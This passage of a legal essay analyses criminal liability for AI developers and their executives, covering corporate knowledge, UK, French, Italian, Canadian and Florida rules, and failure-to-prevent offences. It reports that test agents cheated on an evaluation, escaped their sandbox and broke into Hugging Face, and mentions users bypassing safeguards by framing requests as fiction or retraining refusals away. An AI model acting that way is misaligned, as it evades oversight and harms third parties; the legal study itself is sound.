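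American courts have dealt with a related problem in cases about police searches. Google's software matched a user's email attachments to known images of child abuse, and the company reported him without any employee opening the files. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that investigators should have obtained a warrant before looking at the files, partly because no Google employee had looked at them. Another appeals court had reached the opposite result a year earlier, in *United States v. Miller*, because the match made the contents virtually certain. The reasoning in *Miller* suggests that the software's reliability should matter, although neither case was about a company's guilt.

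By that standard, most flags for violence fall far short of knowledge. A service might, for example, have 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning an attack. If its classifier caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users, it would flag 450 dangerous people and about 500,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 1,000 flagged users would be planning an attack. The company would know that the list probably included dangerous people, but not who they were until someone investigated.

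An unread flag is therefore good evidence of negligence if a careful company would have read it, but it should not normally count as knowledge. A court might reasonably go further in two situations. First, if a manager knew that a certain type of flag was nearly always right and told staff not to open those flags, that could be wilful blindness. Second, if a company lets its software close accounts without human review, it has treated the software's results as reliable enough to act on. The company could still argue, often fairly, that calling the police requires more certainty than closing an account.

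Van Rootselaar's second account is a harder case for a prosecutor than a flag that no one read. OpenAI's servers held the conversations on both accounts, but neither its staff nor, apparently, its software had connected the accounts. If that counted as knowledge, a company would know everything in its databases, including things it had tried to find and missed. The detection system's failure might be evidence of carelessness, depending on how well such systems usually work.

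According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told the court in its defence that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The company offers these figures as evidence that its safeguards worked. A plaintiff could answer that so many refusals to one person were a warning. Software can easily count refusals, so the functional account might treat OpenAI as knowing the total, at least if other developers kept such counts. But the total would not reveal what she was planning, and a refusal does not show that any employee saw the request.

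### Test results and system cards

AI companies test models before releasing them and often publish some of the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, weaknesses and safeguards. Prosecutors could usually prove easily that a company knew what was in its system card, since its employees wrote it. But a test result shows how a model responds to a type of request, and the company learns little from it about who will make that request or why.

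Suppose a system card had reported that users who called their request fiction got advice on planning an attack in 5% of attempts. The card would prove that the developer knew about the method Mother Jones described, but not that it knew Van Rootselaar was using the method or knew she intended to kill anyone, so it would add very little to a charge of aiding and abetting.

The 5% figure could be much more useful for proving recklessness, because a reckless person need not have a particular victim in mind. A driver who races through a town centre is reckless without knowing who will be crossing the road. But the prosecution would also need evidence of how many people were likely to try, how much the answers would help them, and whether the developer had a good reason to release the model.

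A general warning that people might use a model for violence is far less damaging than an internal report that identifies a bypass, shows that users are already exploiting it and recommends a fix. Abuse logs and unpublished evaluations will therefore usually be better evidence than system cards.

British Columbia's lawsuit uses ChatGPT's past failures in a similar way. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province alleges ChatGPT has a "documented history" of validating users in crisis and producing prohibited content, and that OpenAI assured the public it was safe. A candid system card could help a developer answer the allegation about safety assurances, because it is difficult to deceive people about a weakness one has published, but it would also make the history of failures easier to prove.

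Tests that compare versions of a model could be the most revealing, because they bear directly on the decision to deploy. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for Van Rootselaar to obtain violent content. OpenAI disputes this, saying that she complained about the newer updates, wrote that she would use another company's model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If staff had recorded before the release that an update refused fewer violent requests, and managers had released it anyway, those managers would have known that they were increasing a risk. Tests showing an improvement would be good evidence for the defence.

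### Can a model's own predictions show what was foreseeable?

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using the AI system itself as evidence. It focuses mainly on AI agents that plan and act with little supervision and so obscure the human choices behind a harm. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that reproduce copyrighted material on a large scale. The user's instruction was lawful, and no person chose to infringe copyright.

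One proposal is that courts examine three features of an AI system. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictive processing for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. Courts would use these features to trace responsibility to the people who developed, adapted, deployed or used the system, which would not itself become a legal person or a defendant.

The argument about foresight helps prove negligence. If a model can reliably recognise a conversation about a planned attack, its developer had an easy way to look for such conversations and can hardly claim that nobody could have detected them. ChatGPT's refusals might be evidence of that ability, depending on what it refused.

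The argument is much weaker for offences that require actual awareness. A model may be able to predict a danger even though nobody has asked it to, and if it does make a prediction, the company's staff don't know about it until they read it. A court that treated the model's capacity as the developer's foresight would be convicting the developer of an offence that requires recklessness or knowledge on proof only of negligence. Mukherjee and Chang apply their framework to tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust, where a defendant's actual awareness often matters less than in a homicide prosecution.

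Hindsight would also distort the evidence. An expert witness could give a model Van Rootselaar's conversations and ask whether their author was dangerous, but that is a leading question, and a model trained after February 2026 may have learned about the shooting from news reports. A fairer test would use a model that OpenAI had in June 2025 and mix her conversations with thousands from people who wrote about violence and never hurt anyone. If the model ranked hers among the most dangerous without also flagging hundreds of harmless users, the plaintiffs would have strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable. They would still need the reviewers' testimony to show that anyone at OpenAI foresaw the danger.

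## Charging named executives for their own fault

The dispute between OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs is partly about who decided not to call the police. The answer would matter most under a law that convicts executives only for what they personally did or neglected to do. Such a law is a compromise between charging only the company and the responsible officer doctrine, under which having the power to prevent a violation can be enough to convict an executive. Prosecutors must prove that the company committed an offence and that a particular executive was at fault. Legislatures can define that fault in two ways, both of which Britain uses. They can describe it in general terms, or they can require the company to name an executive who takes on a specific duty, then punish that executive for neglecting it.

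### Consent, connivance and neglect

Many British regulatory statutes contain almost the same clause. If a company commits an offence with the consent or connivance of one of its officers, or because of the officer's neglect, the officer is guilty too. The statutes rarely define "consent", "connivance" or "neglect", so the courts have had to.

An officer consents by knowing what the company is doing and agreeing to it. An officer who connives also knows, but says nothing and lets it continue. These definitions come from *Huckerby v Elliott* (1970), a case about a gaming club that operated without the proper licence. Mrs Huckerby, a director, had left the matter to a colleague. A lower court convicted her of neglect, but the High Court quashed the conviction because directors may leave work to a colleague whom they have no reason to distrust.

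In *R v P Ltd* (2007), which followed a fatal forklift accident, the Court of Appeal held that a director could be guilty of neglect without knowing about the dangerous practice, if the circumstances should have prompted the director to check whether proper safety procedures were in place. This is close to the negligence reading of *Park*, and John Park would probably have been guilty of neglect too, given the Philadelphia letter. An officer who had no such warning would be innocent in England but could be guilty under the strict reading of *Park*.

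The clause also covers fewer people than it seems to. Francis Boal, assistant general manager of the London bookshop Foyles, was running the shop during his boss's holiday when inspectors found breaches of fire safety law. In 1992 the Court of Appeal quashed his convictions. It held that a "manager" in such a clause is someone with real authority over company policy, and that Parliament had not meant to punish "underlings".

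### Senior managers under the Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act requires social networks, search engines and some other services to protect their users from illegal content. A company that fails to do so normally faces a fine from the regulator, Ofcom. Managers risk prosecution mainly when the company obstructs or defies Ofcom. The law firm RPC notes in *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* that the Act does not impose "wholesale criminal liability for directors".

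Ofcom can demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the response. If the company ignores the demand, gives false information, or destroys the requested information or encrypts it to stop Ofcom from understanding it, the named manager commits an offence under section 110 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* by failing to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent this. Managers have a defence if they did not know the company had named them. If they produce some evidence for that defence, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

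Under section 199 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, prosecutors can charge someone only if the company missed Ofcom's first deadline, Ofcom then issued a provisional notice and a final decision with a new deadline, and the company missed that one too. If Ofcom has fined the company for an information offence, prosecutors can no longer charge the manager for failing to prevent it. Ofcom therefore sometimes has to choose between fining the company quickly and keeping a prosecution possible.

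Section 202 adds the general clause about consent, connivance and neglect, which applies to officers of foreign as well as British companies and covers nearly every offence a company can commit under the Act. The most important of these offences is in Part 7, *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services*. A company commits it by defying, without a reasonable excuse, a final Ofcom decision about certain duties to protect children or about child sexual exploitation and abuse. An officer who is also guilty can go to prison for up to two years. In 2026 Parliament extended the offence to decisions about intimate images, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026).

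That list does not include fraud. Ofcom can fine a social network for failing to deal with fraudsters, but its managers do not commit a crime merely because the network ignores Ofcom's decision about fraudsters.

It is too early to say how well these offences work, because prosecutors do not appear to have used them against a manager yet. Professor Lorna Woods, who helped to design the Act's approach, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026 that enforcement was only beginning. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former minister, said at the same session that the Act allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

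### Does the Act cover chatbots?

Many chatbots are wholly or partly outside the Act. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it cannot regulate a chatbot whose users interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, that does not search multiple websites or databases, and that cannot generate pornography. Even when a chatbot does search the internet, the Act does not cover everything it writes. The rules on illegal content would not normally cover a scam script that a model wrote for one user without searching.

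This distinction affected Ofcom's response to Grok, xAI's chatbot. People had used Grok's account on the social network X to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom could investigate X over the spread of those images, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

Ministers can close the gap under section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets them amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", which include fraud. On 8 December 2026 the government began consulting on how to use the power. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks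 views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that fraud is one of the risks ministers want to address.

The regulations could make AI executives personally liable, though perhaps only for a narrow range of conduct. Ministers can extend Ofcom's powers to demand information, and the offence for named managers would probably be extended too. For officers to be liable when a company defies a decision about scams, ministers would also have to make it a crime to defy decisions about fraud.

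Parliament has passed a more direct offence for AI tools made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, though it was not yet in force in summer 2026. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets a maximum sentence of five years for making or supplying such a tool. A company's officers are guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it, but not if they were merely neglectful. That restriction is sensible because a conviction for such a serious offence implies far more than poor supervision. The House of Lords also voted in March 2026 to criminalise developing or supplying a chatbot that produces certain content, but RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) still described this as a proposal in June.

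### The Paris investigation of X and Grok

French prosecutors have asked judges to act against named executives over the social network X and its chatbot. The investigation began in January 2025 with suspicions about X's algorithm and the fraudulent extraction of data. Officers searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026.

According to *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026), prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews as the platform's "de facto and legal" managers at the relevant time. Yaccarino had formally held the job. A de facto manager is someone who runs a business, whatever their title. Neither attended on 20 April, and the prosecutor's office said their absence would not stop the investigation.

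On 6 May the office opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. Its statement the next day, from the Parquet de Paris (2026), lists nine groups of suspected offences:

- complicity in possessing child sexual abuse images, and in distributing them as part of an organised group;
- distributing sexual deepfakes without the victims' consent;
- denying crimes against humanity, "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok";
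- collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means;
- processing personal data without adequate security;
- extracting data fraudulently from a computer system, as an organised group;
- tampering with the operation of a computer system, as an organised group;
- violating the secrecy of electronic correspondence;
- running an online platform to enable illegal transactions, as an organised group.

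Prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and xAI under formal investigation. In France this step requires serious or consistent evidence that a suspect took part in an offence. It is not a finding of guilt, and the judges can still drop the case. If the suspects failed to answer a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation. Musk had denied the original accusations in July 2025 and called the investigation "politically motivated", according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

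The judges had apparently not granted the request by late August. Noude reports that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the prosecutor's office, was then still calling, in a forthcoming book, for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. As of the last clear information, prosecutors had made their request and nobody had gone on trial.

The statement does not explain what either executive did. It lists the suspected offences and the suspects separately, without making clear which offence prosecutors attribute to whom. This matters particularly for Yaccarino, who announced her departure in July 2025. Ofcom first contacted X about the Grok deepfakes in January 2026. It would be hard to blame her for safeguards that were someone else's responsibility by then, though some of the other suspected offences may date from her time in charge.

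### Managers and delegation in French law

French criminal law starts from the rule that people are responsible only for their own acts. A company is guilty of an offence that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf, but the company's guilt does not make its other managers guilty or protect the person who committed the offence. Describing Musk as a de facto manager may help show that he had the power to change how X and Grok worked. To convict him of complicity, prosecutors would still have to prove that he knowingly helped with the crime.

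French courts are stricter with heads of businesses when employees break rules on matters such as workplace safety. The head has a personal duty to make sure employees follow those rules, and courts readily infer from a breach that the head failed to supervise them. The usual defence is delegation. In a group of judgments on 11 March 1993, France's highest criminal court held that, unless a statute provides otherwise, heads of businesses can escape liability if they took no personal part in the offence and prove they had delegated the task to someone with the necessary competence, authority and means.

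The delegate then becomes liable instead. The company can still be guilty, because the courts treat the delegate as its representative. Park might have had a better defence in France if his subordinates had enough power and money to clean the warehouse. But delegation would not help Musk if prosecutors proved that he personally made the relevant decisions about Grok.

France also protects managers who cause harm indirectly and unintentionally. They are guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety duty, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk they could not have been unaware of. A company can be guilty of the same offence through ordinary negligence. If a user killed someone with a model's help, the executive who approved its release would probably count as an indirect cause, so prosecutors would find the company considerably easier to convict.

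### Italy's planned offence

Italy has considered an offence aimed more directly at AI developers. Its Law 132 of 2025, which took effect that October, instructed the government to create one or more crimes of failing to adopt or update security measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems. The failure could be intentional or negligent, but it would have to create a concrete danger to life, public or individual safety, or national security. The government also had to clarify when individuals and companies are responsible, taking into account how much control a person actually had over the system.

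The law only authorised the government to create these offences by decree within 12 months. It is unclear whether the government met that deadline, and without a decree no one can be charged with them.

The plan is still a useful model because prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive shared a user's criminal purpose, or wait for someone to die. Its emphasis on real control would also help protect junior staff. But the plan probably would not cover the impersonation scam, because losing savings does not normally endanger life or physical safety.

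### Fair notice and scapegoats

An executive whom the company has named for a specific duty knows in advance what the law requires, unlike many officers charged under *Dotterweich*. Requiring personal fault also means that a conviction reflects the executive's own wrongdoing, and that colleagues who did their jobs properly face little risk of conviction. British law already makes banks assign responsibilities to named senior managers, so the idea is not impractical.

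But a company could name someone expendable. The Online Safety Act limits this by requiring the named person to have a significant role in the relevant part of the business, though such a person may still be unable to delay a launch. The best protection would be to require companies to give the named executive every power needed to perform the duty.

Delegation creates a similar problem. A rule that ignored it would punish chief executives for sensibly giving tasks to the people who understand them best. But a company could also use delegation to shift criminal risk to people lower down while its senior executives kept making the important decisions. The French test is a good answer to this in principle, but a court may struggle to tell whether a delegate really had the authority that an internal document described, particularly if nobody had ever tried to use that authority.

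Executives abroad are harder to prosecute. French investigators could question Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, because officers arrested him when his plane landed near Paris in August 2024, but Musk stayed away. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and denying crimes against humanity is not a crime in the United States. A warrant could make it risky for Musk to travel to Europe, but a company with European customers and revenue is much easier to punish than an American executive who stays at home.

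Neglect can also be difficult to prove when knowledge is most scattered. Under *Huckerby*, executives can trust their staff until something gives them a reason not to, so an executive who hears no bad news has a good defence. A statute could weaken that defence by requiring the named executive to check particular things, such as recent abuse reports, before approving a release. The failure to check would then be the fault, and prosecutors would not need to show that something had made the executive suspicious.

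### The chief executive and the product lead

Under the Online Safety Act as it stands, neither person in the impersonation-scam example would be guilty. The Act may not cover the model, and failing to prevent fraud is not itself an offence under it. Suppose instead that the company had missed the seven-day deadline for closing a recorded bypass, and that the statute contained the usual British clause on officers' liability.

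The chief executive did not consent or connive, because nobody had mentioned the bypass. A charge of neglect would depend on whether the one-page summary should have prompted questions, as it would under the negligence reading of *Park*. The chief executive had no particular reason to distrust the people who wrote the summary, so an acquittal is likely.

The product lead is more clearly at fault because they postponed the fix, apparently without finding out what might happen in the meantime. That looks like neglect, even though the lead had not heard about the scammers. But *Boal* might prevent a conviction. A lead who sets policy for the company's main product could be an officer, but one of a dozen product managers probably would not be, and the person most at fault would then escape conviction.

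A duty assigned by name would remove that uncertainty. If the company had named the product lead as responsible for the seven-day deadline, the lead could hardly claim to have taken all reasonable steps while holding back a finished repair. If it had named the chief executive, the court would have to consider what the chief executive had done to make sure staff met the deadline. A reasonable step would have been to require reports of every bypass still open after a few days. Without any such arrangement, the chief executive would probably be guilty despite the reassuring summary.

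If French courts treated the deadline like a workplace safety rule, the chief executive might claim to have delegated the repair to the product lead. The lead had the authority to install the fix but did not receive the analyst's reports, and so arguably lacked the means to know which repairs were urgent. If the court agreed, the delegation would fail and the chief executive would remain liable. The failure to send the analyst's log to the product lead could therefore lead to a conviction in France, even though the chief executive's ignorance of that log would be a good defence in England.

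## Offences of failing to prevent harm

A company commits a failure-to-prevent offence when a defined wrong occurs, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures for preventing it. Because the trial is mainly about the company's precautions, the court can skip most of the work of establishing what an executive knew or should have checked, which a trial for personal fault requires. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone at the top of the company had a guilty mind or add up what its employees knew. Britain has such offences for bribery, tax evasion and fraud. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Darryl Slabe, 2026) proposes adapting the fraud offence to AI.

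### How the fraud offence works

Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* came into force on 1 September 2025. The prosecution must prove three things:

1. The defendant is a large organisation. In the previous financial year it must have met at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. A parent company counts its whole group, and foreign companies can qualify.
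2. An associate of the organisation committed a listed fraud offence, or aided and abetted one. Employees, agents and subsidiaries are associates, and so is anyone else who performs services on the organisation's behalf.
3. The associate intended to benefit the organisation, directly or indirectly, or a client whom the associate was serving on its behalf.

The organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that its prevention procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances at the time of the fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. The penalty is a fine, and section 199 does not make any individual guilty.

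Suppose a salesperson at an AI company commits fraud by lying about a model's safeguards to win a contract with a bank. Under section 199, the company is guilty unless it can show, for example, that it trained its sales staff and checked what they told customers. Under respondeat superior, it would be guilty however well it had trained them, and under England's senior-manager rule, it would be guilty only if the salesperson was senior enough.

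Criminal courts don't normally make defendants prove their innocence. The usual justification for making a company prove it was careful is that it holds the evidence about its own procedures. British workplace safety law has a similar rule, which the Court of Appeal upheld in *R v Davies* (2002). The justification fits AI developers well, since they hold the test results, abuse logs and release records. The drawback is that a jury must convict even if it thinks the company is just as likely to have been careful as careless.

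### The enforcement record

Prosecutors had not used section 199 in any publicised case by August 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026). The Serious Fraud Office (2026), which investigates the most complex cases, would not say whether it had opened any investigations under it. A year is too short to draw conclusions, because large fraud investigations usually take several years.

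The bribery offence gives a better idea of what to expect. In May 2026 a judge approved a deferred prosecution agreement with the manufacturer Ultra Electronics, which accepted that it had failed to prevent bribery when it used agents to seek public contracts abroad. Under such an agreement, prosecutors suspend the charges while the company keeps to the terms. Ultra agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs, and to report on its compliance programme for three years. Trowers & Hamlins' *Early lessons from Ultra Electronics* explains that the company had reported itself in 2018 and that its owners and leaders had changed since the events. According to New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026), the agreement was only the twelfth in Britain and the first in five years.

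Contested trials are rare. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm, after rejecting its argument that its anti-bribery procedures were adequate. The Serious Fraud Office charged United Insurance Brokers with failing to prevent bribery in June 2025. If that case goes to trial, it will be the first such charge the office has put to a jury (Mondaq, *SFO update*, 2025). The accountancy firm Bennett Verby, charged under the tax evasion offence, has a provisional trial date in September 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2025).

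Clifford Chance expects that prosecutors will often find the senior-manager rule easier to use than section 199, because they do not have to prove that the manager meant to benefit the company. That is plausible when a senior manager committed the crime. Section 199 is more useful when the offender was a junior person who worked for the company in some way.

### Why section 199 misses most AI misuse

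A scammer who uses a chatbot buys a service from its developer rather than working for it, so is not an associate. The scammer also intends to benefit personally, and although the developer may receive a subscription fee, the purpose of the fraud is not to enrich the developer.

There is one narrow exception. An account manager who knowingly helped a fraudster in order to keep a valuable customer might be guilty of aiding and abetting the fraud. The account manager *is* an associate, so the company would then need to prove that its procedures were reasonable.

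Ministers can add offences to the statutory list and lower or remove the size threshold, but they have no similar power to change who counts as an associate. Parliament would therefore have to create a new offence to cover misuse by customers.

### The July 2026 break-in

The incident that prompted Slabe's proposal arose during OpenAI's internal testing and did not involve a customer. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working on a security incident with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing AI agents with reduced safeguards. While trying to cheat on the test, the agents escaped from their test environment onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and at least one other company. Slabe reports that outside investigators found about 700 agents had taken part.

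Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company did not learn about the break-in until a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

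When a customer misuses a model, someone outside the company is guilty, but in July there was no guilty person. A person who had done what the agents did would have committed several crimes, but an AI agent is not a legal person, and OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. Slabe concludes that the conduct was criminal in substance but that no existing offence squarely fitted it.

The case against OpenAI is in another respect easier than a case about misuse, because OpenAI could not argue that a user's free choice had caused the harm. OpenAI chose the test, weakened the safeguards and ran the agents itself.

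### Slabe's proposed offence

Slabe, a former lawyer who has advised on public policy in Australia, would require the prosecution to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by the statute.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system, either by releasing it or by using it internally.

The company would have a defence if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing the harm or "materially assisting or encouraging" it. Slabe describes this as in substance a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. After a conviction, a court could order the company to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation while it built a supervised compliance programme.

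This departs further from section 199 than it may seem, because the British offence requires a crime by a person who meant to benefit the company. Slabe's offence is based on harm instead, so that prosecutors never have to fit a machine's behaviour to the elements of a human crime. But much harm involves no crime. If a model gives mistaken medical advice or a trading program makes a lawful but disastrous bet, the developer might have to prove in a criminal court that it had been careful. A legislature could avoid this by listing the harms covered, such as deaths, computer break-ins and losses from fraud.

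The threshold would also need care. Slabe acknowledges that the damage in July was contained, so a high threshold might exclude the incident that led him to propose the offence. A monetary threshold would have to specify whether prosecutors could combine different victims' losses. If 1,000 pensioners each lost £2,000, the total would be £2 million, but no single fraud would be large.

His wording leaves some doubt about whether the offence covers misuse by customers. The first element requires that the system *caused* the harm, while the defence also mentions assisting and encouraging it. A developer could argue that the scammer caused the pensioners' losses and that the model only helped. To cover misuse, legislators would have to add material assistance to the first element.

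### Why Slabe rejects strict liability

Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability in civil cases, where the aim is to compensate victims, and would accept it for regulatory breaches such as missing a reporting deadline. But he thinks that convicting a company of a serious offence when it was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation such a conviction is supposed to express. He also worries that strict criminal liability would be hard to pass into law and would deter useful work.

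His point about condemnation is persuasive, because a conviction tells the public little about a company if careful and careless companies are convicted of the same offence. His point about useful work is weaker. He argues that activities subject to strict liability usually have narrow benefits, as transporting nuclear waste does, whereas AI has very broad uses. But food and medicine are at least as widely useful, and American sellers have faced strict criminal liability for them for more than a century.

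Slabe's American precedents are not especially close to his proposal either. *Park* excuses only officers who were powerless, a much narrower defence than reasonable care. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 over its inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, but that offence required a wilful failure. Slabe's combination of a reversed burden and no underlying crime would be new, although Congress has punished companies for bad compliance before.

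### Treating the system's conduct as the company's

Diamantis, who proposed the functional account of corporate knowledge, offers a different solution when no human committed a crime. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), he argues that a company acts through an algorithm if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it. Signs of control include the power to design, monitor, modify, override and shut down the algorithm. Uber had all these powers over the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, so a court could say that Uber itself killed her, though it would still have to decide whether Uber was at fault.

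The break-in at Hugging Face would probably be OpenAI's own act under the same test, since the company controlled the agents and was testing them for its own purposes. But computer crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and Diamantis's test covers neither. He has suggested elsewhere that courts could infer a company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe replies that such a pattern would be hard to prove.

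Slabe also objects that attribution ignores a company's precautions, because the company is treated as having done whatever its agent did. This is a fair criticism of *Employed Algorithms* (2022), which would make a company liable as if the algorithm were a human employee, at least if courts also used respondeat superior to decide fault. It is less fair to the 2021 article, where Diamantis wants to combine his test with a better theory of fault. Under one candidate, courts would consider what state of mind an average company of the same size and type would have had. Precautions could then matter a great deal, and the main differences from Slabe's offence would be who has to prove them and whether there must be an underlying crime.

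Diamantis's test does not usually cover misuse by customers. In his example, a company fully controls a social media platform, but a user exploits it for crime. The user's conduct counts as the company's only if the company profits from the illegal use. An AI developer that charges by usage earns something from scammers, so a court would have to decide whether that benefit was substantial.

The theory of liability for harm caused by algorithms is still unsettled. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis concluded that most available liability models for holding one party responsible for such harm fail his criteria.

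### Florida's proposal

On 8 September 2026 James Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general whose office is investigating OpenAI, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products "aid or abet" crimes. The law would cover businesses that own, control or distribute an AI system, including those with practical control over its design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Courts could fine a company, order it to pay victims, place it under outside monitoring or suspend its business in Florida. Uthmeier also wants to hold companies accountable when scammers use their products, as Fox 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026) reports.

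Uthmeier's office announced the proposal without a bill, and no text appeared to be public by early December. It is therefore unclear what a company would have to know or intend, or whether it could defend itself by proving that it had taken precautions. The office has also not explained how a prosecutor would show that a chatbot had "participated" in a crime. The legislature's next regular session begins in March, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026).

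If participation requires someone at the company to intend the crime, the law would add penalties but reach few companies that prosecutors cannot already charge. If a chatbot's answers alone count as participation, the company would be strictly liable for them. Uthmeier's argument points towards the second version. He said of AI companies that "they design, they control, and they significantly profit" from chatbots (Fox 13 News, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 2026). Control and profit are also Diamantis's two conditions, but Diamantis uses them only to establish whose act it was and requires the prosecution to prove fault separately.

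The word "distribute" in Florida's law could apply broadly. Hugging Face, the victim of July's break-in, distributes models that other organisations have made, so it might become a defendant.

### Canada's lapsed offence

The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, which lapsed in January 2025. CIPPIC explains that the Act would have made it an offence to make an AI system available while knowing, or being reckless as to whether, it was likely to cause serious harm or substantial damage to property. The offence would have applied only if such harm or damage occurred. Mondaq's *Primer on AI regulation in Canada* adds that the defendant must have acted "without lawful excuse".

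This offence targets the deployment decision directly, and prosecutors would not have to show that the company shared a user's purpose. But the word "likely" is ambiguous when millions of people use the same system. If one conversation in ten million contributes to serious harm, any single conversation is very unlikely to do so, but a model that handles a billion conversations a week would contribute to serious harm about 100 times a week. Almost no developer would be guilty if a court considered each use separately, but if the court considered all uses together, the developer of any popular chatbot might be guilty unless it had a lawful excuse.

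The offence also brings back the problem of knowledge scattered across a company. Because it requires knowledge or recklessness, a Canadian prosecutor would normally have to find a senior officer who had that state of mind and failed to act. A failure-to-prevent offence has no such requirement.

### Open weights, removed safeguards and the scam

Section 199 would not apply to a developer in any of the three situations below, because neither a downloader nor a customer is an associate of the developer. The results under the other designs assume that Slabe's offence covers material assistance.

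| Design | The developer publishes the weights and a stranger uses them for crime | A customer removes the safeguards | The impersonation scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slabe's offence | Guilty unless its precautions before release were reasonable | Depends on whether the altered model is still the developer's system | Probably guilty |
| Diamantis's test | Probably not the company's act | Not the company's act if the customer has taken control | Probably not the company's act |
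| Florida's proposal | Possibly guilty as a distributor | Unclear | Unclear, though scams are one of its targets |
| Canada's offence | Guilty if a senior officer knew or was reckless about the danger, and serious harm followed | The same, if the danger included removal of the safeguards | Not guilty |

Diamantis's test could let a developer escape responsibility by publishing a model's weights. The developer can then no longer monitor the model or shut it down, so it has much less of the control that would make the model's conduct its own. Slabe's offence avoids this problem because releasing the model is a form of deployment. The developer would have to rely on what it did before release, such as testing how the model behaves after someone has deliberately retrained it.

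A prosecutor could argue that the only reasonable precaution was not to publish the model. Under the impossibility defence in *Park*, accepting the same argument could amount to a ban on releasing models. That risk is lower here because a court judging reasonableness can weigh the danger of release against the benefits to researchers and small businesses, which the impossibility defence does not allow.

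Removed safeguards are a bigger problem for Slabe's second element, which requires the defendant to have both developed and deployed the system. Suppose a customer retrains an open model so that it never refuses, then sells access to it. The developer will say that the system is now the customer's, and the customer will say that it did not develop the model. A statute should make each company liable for failing to take the precautions it could have taken. The customer could have left the safeguards in place. The developer could have tested how easily retraining removed them, and if it offered retraining on its own servers, it could also have checked the retrained model and withdrawn it. However, if the statute copied section 199's size threshold, a ten-person company selling the altered model would probably escape liability.

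In the impersonation-scam example, the chief executive's ignorance would not help the company under Slabe's offence. If the pensioners' losses exceeded the threshold, the company would have to prove that its precautions were reasonable. It had tested the model, employed an abuse analyst and prepared a fix. But it launched without installing the fix, and it had no reliable way to get the analyst's log to the person who approved the release. A jury would probably convict, and would not need to find that the company knew something nobody there had worked out.

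A prosecution for the Canadian offence would fail in the same example for two reasons. First, the chief executive was not reckless, because nobody had mentioned the danger. Second, the offence covered serious physical or psychological harm and damage to property, while a separate offence for economic loss required an intent to defraud the public, as Gilbert + Tobin's *Canada's proposed AI law* explains. Prosecutors would have had to show that losing their savings had caused the pensioners serious psychological harm, and that someone senior had foreseen that harm.

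### Who decides what was reasonable

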